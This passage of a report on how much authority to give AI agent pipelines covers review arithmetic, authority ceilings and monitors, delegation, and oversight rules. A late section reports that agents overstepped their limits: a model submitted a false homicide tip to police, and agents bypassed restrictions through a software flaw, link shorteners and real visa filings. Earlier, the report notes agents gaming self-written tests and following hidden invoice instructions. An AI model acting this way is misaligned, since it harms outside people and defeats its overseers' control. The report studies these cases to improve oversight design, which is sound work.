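Reaching a 95% target with the ten-step pipeline would require a much better warning signal. Suppose reviewers have time for 30% of all runs and get 90% of those right. The runs accepted without review then have to be right 97% of the time, so the signal must send about 92% of the bad runs to reviewers. Stated confidence falls far short of that. Disagreement between several samples of the same step may be a better signal, and designers can test it the same way.

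READY could compare many thresholds without rerunning the agents because the review happened after the agents had finished. If a person steps in partway through, for example to approve an action before the agent takes it, the agent's later steps may change, so the designer has to rerun the pipeline under each policy.

### When good results hide a weak agent

Effective review can make a pipeline look as if it no longer needs review. In Azevedo's software workflow, the reviewer's step is right 62% of the time before correction and 90% after. A manager who sees only the 90% might decide to drop the correction, and nearly four outputs in ten would then be wrong. Azevedo calls this masking, because the correction hides how weak the agent is.

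Masking also hides an agent's decline. The two figures imply that correction repairs about 74% of the errors at this step. At that rate, if the agent's raw success rate falls from 62% to 50%, delivered quality falls only from 90% to 87%. The three-point drop may look like ordinary variation, even though the people or models correcting the agent have almost a third more errors to deal with. In Azevedo's simulations, policies based on delivered quality alone gave agents 36% too much authority. That result comes from a model, not from real companies, but the arithmetic behind it applies wherever somebody corrects an agent's work.

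Azevedo's remedy is to record whether each output was right both before and after correction. In the software workflow, 28 of every 100 outputs are corrected and another ten are wrong but go unnoticed, so counting only the corrections would put the raw success rate at 72% instead of 62%. To find the true rate, someone has to check a random sample of outputs from before the review with particular care. A sample of 200 would give an estimate within about seven points of the true rate.

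Selective escalation makes such samples more important, because reviewers see only the cases that the pipeline flags as uncertain. If the agent starts making mistakes with high confidence, the pipeline will accept them all and nobody will review them. Reviewers should therefore spend part of their time checking a random selection of accepted work, even when delivered quality is high.

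## Granting authority to a pipeline with a known limit

Suppose better checking and fewer agent steps have brought the web shop's pipeline to the required 95%. One run in twenty still goes wrong, and the harm depends on what the agents have authority to do. The shop can correct a bad product description in a minute, but it may never recover a payment to the wrong supplier.

### What an undetected error costs

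The earlier break-even calculation compared b, the benefit of a correct output, with L, the loss from a wrong one. To decide how much authority an agent should have, the shop also needs to know R, the cost of reviewing an action. If the agent acts alone and is right with probability p, each action is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × L

If a person reviews each action first and repairs a share c of the errors, the average becomes

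q × b − (1 − q) × L − R, with q = p + (1 − p) × c

Review therefore pays for itself when

R < (1 − p) × c × (b + L)

The shop should choose whichever arrangement is worth more, and withhold the authority if both lose money. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, a correct action saves 2 euros of staff time, a review costs 1 euro, and the reviewer catches 65% of errors (all invented figures):

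| Action | Loss from an undetected error | Average value, agent alone | Average value with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update a product description | 5 euros | +1.65 euros | +0.88 euros |
| Make a payment that nobody can recall | 500 euros | −23.10 euros | −7.79 euros |

Reviewing a description costs 1 euro and saves only 23 cents. Reviewing a payment saves over 16 euros, but the agent still loses money on payments and would break even only if the reviewer caught 96% of its errors. The shop would do better to have its staff make these payments.

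At these prices, the agent should act alone if an undetected error costs less than about 29 euros, act with review if it costs between 29 and 55 euros, and not act if it costs more. The cost of an error has to include harm to people outside the company, or the rule will favour actions that shift losses onto them.

The relevant success rate covers the action and every step before it. If the tenth step of the ten-step pipeline makes a payment and is 97% reliable, it still receives correct input only 76% of the time, so 73.7% of payments are right. At that rate, an agent acting alone comes out ahead on average only if a wrong action costs less than 2.8 times what a right one brings in. At 95%, a wrong action can cost up to 19 times as much before the agent loses money.

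### The case for more autonomy

People who want agents to have more autonomy point first to the time approvals take, since each one stops the run until a person is free. In *Beyond Code Generation*, a review of research on agents in software development, Bhati (2026) warns against under-delegation, in which an expensive engineer does repetitive, well-verified work that an agent could safely do.

Bhati cites a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous ones. Software releases rose by only 30%, even with autonomous agents. Review and integration may be holding back releases, but people also find faults at those stages, so the figures don't show how much of the delay a company could safely remove.

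Approvals, like other checks, can introduce errors. If each of ten approvals spoils 0.5% of runs, together they spoil almost 5%, which is all the error the user of the ten-step pipeline can accept.

Another argument is that people stop reading what they approve. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international report on AI safety research, discusses this problem. Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity both told a US government consultation that users who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only uncertain or higher-impact actions to people. Reviewing ten actions a day carefully may well protect a company better than approving 300 without reading them.

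Anthropic has also measured how users grant autonomy in practice. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary of the results, which were published in February 2026, experienced users more often let agents proceed without individual approvals, but they also interrupt them more often. Agents ask for input more often as tasks get more complex. With experience, people seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This doesn't show that watching catches as many errors as approving each action. Experienced users may also be the people whose work suits agents best, since those whose work suits them less may have stopped using them.

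Some evidence about an agent comes only from using it. A company can get part of this evidence without granting the agent authority, by having it propose actions and comparing them with what staff do. But such a trial can't show how the agent deals with the consequences of its own actions, such as a supplier's angry reply to a late payment.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues (2025) oppose developing fully autonomous agents. They argue that the risk to people never falls as autonomy rises, so agents that leave people with meaningful oversight offer a better balance of risk and benefit than agents that act entirely alone. This summary of their argument comes from *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026), a paper on regulated uses such as public administration.

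The argument is sound when overseers do their job, because each person removed is one fewer chance to stop an error. It is weaker when they approve everything unread, since removing them takes away little protection.

Risk also depends on what an agent can reach. Safin and Balta therefore treat agency (what a system can perceive and affect) separately from autonomy. At the lowest of their five levels of agency, a model only reasons about the text it receives. The other four add, in order, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo, and changes that are hard to undo.

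More autonomy makes sense when a pipeline is more reliable than it needs to be. Suppose the shop has cut its pipeline to four agent steps, each 97% reliable, and its checkers repair 83% of new errors. The pipeline then delivers 98.0%, three points above the requirement. The shop could remove some human reviews and let the catch rate fall to about 58% before quality dropped below 95%, though it would need to keep some of that margin if the workflow were unpredictable. More autonomy can't create a margin for the unchecked ten-step pipeline, which has none.

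A quality margin alone does not justify full autonomy when errors are irreversible or harm people who never agreed to take part. A 98% success rate does not show whom the failures harm or how badly. Mitchell and colleagues' position is strongest in these cases.

### Designs that limit authority

Between asking about everything and asking about nothing, a designer has several options. Safin and Balta describe six architectural tactics, including these:

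| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checkpoint | The run always pauses at a set step, where a person approves, corrects or rejects the work | Reviewers may stop reading carefully |
| Conditional escalation | The agent pauses if its confidence is low, its inputs conflict or the case is outside its scope | Confident mistakes go through |
| Staged write | The agent creates a draft or pending record, which takes effect only after a separate step | It helps only if someone finds the error in time |
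| Narrow permissions | The agent lacks tools it doesn't need, and the tools it has reject targets or values outside set limits | The designer has to foresee which limits matter |

Narrow permissions don't rely on the agent's cooperation. If the shop's refund tool rejects any amount above 50 euros, the agent can't issue a larger refund, whether it misreads its instructions or ignores them.

Staged writes reduce the average loss from an error but not how often errors occur, and they help only if the writes are checked during the holding period. Suppose the shop holds each payment for a day, and a program that compares payments with purchase orders finds 90% of the wrong ones, which then cost 5 euros each to cancel. The average loss from an error falls from 500 euros to 54.50, but the agent acting alone would still lose about 80 cents per payment. If the program found 98% of the errors, the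 average loss would fall to 14.90 euros, and the agent would gain about 1.15 euros per payment.

Safin and Balta show how the tactics combine in a public-sector organisation that sorts incoming documents. The agent reads each item, chooses the responsible unit, writes a summary and sends it by email. Its developers gave it a tool for sending email and blocked it from writing data outside this task. They considered having an expert approve every dispatch, but as accuracy improved they dropped that checkpoint and kept only escalation for low-confidence items. They saw no need for staged writes because the human recipients would notice a misdirected item.

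That design seems reasonable for routine mail. But Safin and Balta class sending an email as a reversible action, which is questionable if the email contains personal data and goes to the wrong unit. They also don't give the error rates before and after the change, so the case shows how to choose among the tactics but not how well they work. The design depends heavily on the classifier's confidence predicting its mistakes, and the confidence of the agents in Chatrath and colleagues' clinical audits often didn't predict theirs.

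### Authority earned under a fixed ceiling

Companies often want to start an agent with little authority and add more as it proves reliable. Bengio and colleagues endorse letting a company relax its approval requirements once an agent has demonstrated reliability. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) accepts gradual increases but argues that they need an upper limit that no amount of good performance can raise.

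In their model, a grant of authority fixes three things at the start. The ceiling B is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under the grant. The active authority P is the part of B that it may use now. A list of permitted changes determines when the grant remains valid. If the agent or its surrounding software proposes a new level of authority, a separate monitor allows only the part that lies within the ceiling:

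new P = proposed P ∩ B

For example, the web shop might let its coding agent edit files and run tests, and set a ceiling that also allows uploading code to a test server. The agent could gain access to the test server through good results, but a person would have to issue a new grant before it could access the live shop. The monitor can reduce the agent's authority at any time, without evidence.

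Some changes suspend the grant even if the agent's next action would be within the ceiling. These could include a new model, an extra network tool, or a new phase of the task, such as moving from testing code to releasing it. Mistakes have more serious consequences during a release, even though the model and its tools haven't changed.

An agent shouldn't produce the evidence for its own promotion, because it would then partly control how much authority it gets. A coding agent that writes its own tests can pass them by writing easy ones. Even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone, its tests may share the misunderstanding in its code. Zhang and Zhang would still use such results to decide how much of the existing authority ceiling to activate. But the results don't make the ceiling any safer. A stronger guarantee needs at least one condition the agent can't meet by itself, such as a test by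 an independent evaluator or a new signature from a person.

An agent that performs well may still be vulnerable to manipulation. It might make a thousand ordinary payments correctly and then follow a hidden instruction in a fraudulent invoice.

Giving an agent authority over irreversible actions requires a lot of evidence. In the payment example, an agent acting alone breaks even only if it is right more than 99.6% of the time. To be 95% sure that the agent is this accurate, the shop would need about 750 representative payments in a row without an error. Changing the model could make much of that record irrelevant.

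Zhang and Zhang prove that no protected effect can fall outside the user's ceilings if four conditions hold. The monitor has to see every protected action, and its estimate of what the action will do must never be too narrow. Any authority the agent passes on must stay within a ceiling set by a user, and the agent must have no control over the monitor. The proof takes little more than a line:

actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ P ⊆ B

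The theorem is useful mainly as a list of what an engineer has to get right. It doesn't guarantee that actions within the ceiling are correct, so an agent with permission to refund up to 50 euros could still repeatedly refund the wrong customers. Zhang and Zhang haven't tested the model on real agents, and they leave open how a company should choose a ceiling low enough to give real protection without interrupting useful work.

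### When agents delegate to other agents

An agent with authority may pass part of its work to another agent that the user has never evaluated. Zhang and Zhang argue that a sub-agent should not automatically receive all of its creator's authority. Suppose the shop's customer-service agent can read orders and issue refunds, and it creates a sub-agent to find an order. The sub-agent should be able to read orders but not issue refunds, and the shop should be able to trace that permission back to the original grant.

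When a limit applies to quantity, an agent's sub-agents should draw on one shared allowance. Otherwise, a customer-service agent that may issue 20 refunds a day could create five sub-agents with the same limit, which together could issue 100 a day.

Safin and Balta note that an error by a sub-agent is harder to attribute than an error in a direct human decision, so the records have to continue across each handover. If a company logs only the last agent's action, it might learn which agent sent a wrong refund but not which one misread the order. Bengio and colleagues recommend that the operator of the orchestration layer, the software that assigns work to the agents, keep coherent oversight of the whole chain.

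### The autonomy budget

Bhati treats autonomy as something a company spends. Each task uses up money, risk and human attention, and all three are limited. Among the possible ways of doing a task, the company should choose the one with the highest

expected value − w₁ × cost − w₂ × expected loss from failure − w₃ × human attention

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect the company's priorities. Mandatory security rules are outside the formula, so a high expected value can't justify breaking them.

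The expected-loss rule can be extended to cases where a company can't buy more reviewing time. Suppose a reviewer has 480 minutes a day, and the shop produces 200 descriptions that take two minutes each to review and 40 payments that take six minutes each. Reviewing everything would take 640 minutes. By the earlier figures, a minute spent on payments saves about 2.70 euros and a minute spent on descriptions saves 0.11 euros, so the reviewer should check all the payments first.

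The money budget matters most on long tasks. Bhati cites SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming tasks. Attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average, and no system succeeded on more than 30% of first attempts. Bhati calls it over-delegation to let agents use that much computing and review time on work that is hard to check or could do widespread damage. One remedy is to stop an agent, or hand its task to a person, when further attempts no longer bring measurable progress.

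A limit on the number of actions also protects against errors that come in clusters. If the payment agent misreads a supplier's new invoice format, it may get every payment to that supplier wrong. With 500 euros at stake each time, a person who checks after every 20 payments limits the loss to 10,000 euros. Calculating the expected loss one payment at a time would not reveal this danger. Bhati offers the budget as a proposal for others to test, so it has no track record yet.

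### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes actions that its Claude models took on real websites without the company intending them. The report groups the cases into four kinds: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool.

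In the case that drew the most attention, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 the model came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for public tips. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page did not describe a suspect, and submitted the form.

The model's instructions had forbidden it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to the report, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they "did not rule out form submissions". A false tip in a murder investigation is clearly destructive, but the rule left that judgement to the model. A tool that refused to submit any form outside a list of test sites would not have depended on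 the model's judgement.

The model had also done its literal assignment, which was to carry out a task on the page. A check for task completion alone might have passed the run, so output quality and authority need separate checks.

Most of the other cases involved what Anthropic calls "persistence", where Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An incident with US visa forms seems to fit this pattern. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents sent 20 incomplete applications to the State Department in May and August after their practice environments failed to load.

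In Chen and colleagues' experiment on planted faults, the model recovered from every tool failure in the main task by doing the calculation itself. Such persistence is often useful, but an agent may not distinguish between a broken tool and a deliberate limit on its authority, so training it to work around broken tools may also teach it to work around those limits.

The link-shortening cases show that limits on tools can fail too. If a tool decides what to allow by reading the web address, a shortened link can hide the real destination. The monitor then approves a request with wider effects than it appears to have, which breaks one of the conditions in Zhang and Zhang's proof. A safer tool would check the final destination before fetching anything.

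Anthropic did not find the tip in its test logs until September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days after it was sent. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The evidence was in the logs the whole time, but logs protect people only if a person or program reads them and raises an alarm.

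The tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it and it never reached investigators. Anthropic describes the real-world impact of all the cases as minimal. That is a fair description of the outcome, but Anthropic had no part in stopping this tip. If detectives had spent a week looking for the witness, withdrawing the tip would not have given them back the time. A stop button would have been little use either, because submitting a form takes only a moment.

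Anthropic responded by changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. Cutting off access is the more dependable measure because it works even if the model's behaviour doesn't improve, but it prevents any test that needs the live web.

### Official guidance and law

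The Singapore Consensus recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk, sensitivity and reversibility of each action. People can approve actions in advance, monitor agents as they work, review batches of actions afterwards or use other AI systems to help with oversight. Bengio and colleagues cite guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, which lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Under that guidance, sending a tip to the police would have needed approval because nobody can reliably undo it.

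The companion report also recommends that people be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions through controls that the agent can't tamper with. Stopping an agent doesn't undo its changes, so whoever controls the system it runs in is responsible for reversing them where necessary. Google Cloud suggests grouping actions into bundles that a person can reverse together. These recommendations draw mostly on what companies and governments already do or propose, and there is little evidence so far about which prevent the most harm.

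The European Union's AI Act makes some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, interrupt it and override or reverse its output. These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the kind of system.

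Cross reports that the White House responded to Anthropic's disclosures by demanding that AI companies immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after finding the tip. A disclosure rule could shorten those nine days, but not the 72 days before anyone at the company noticed.
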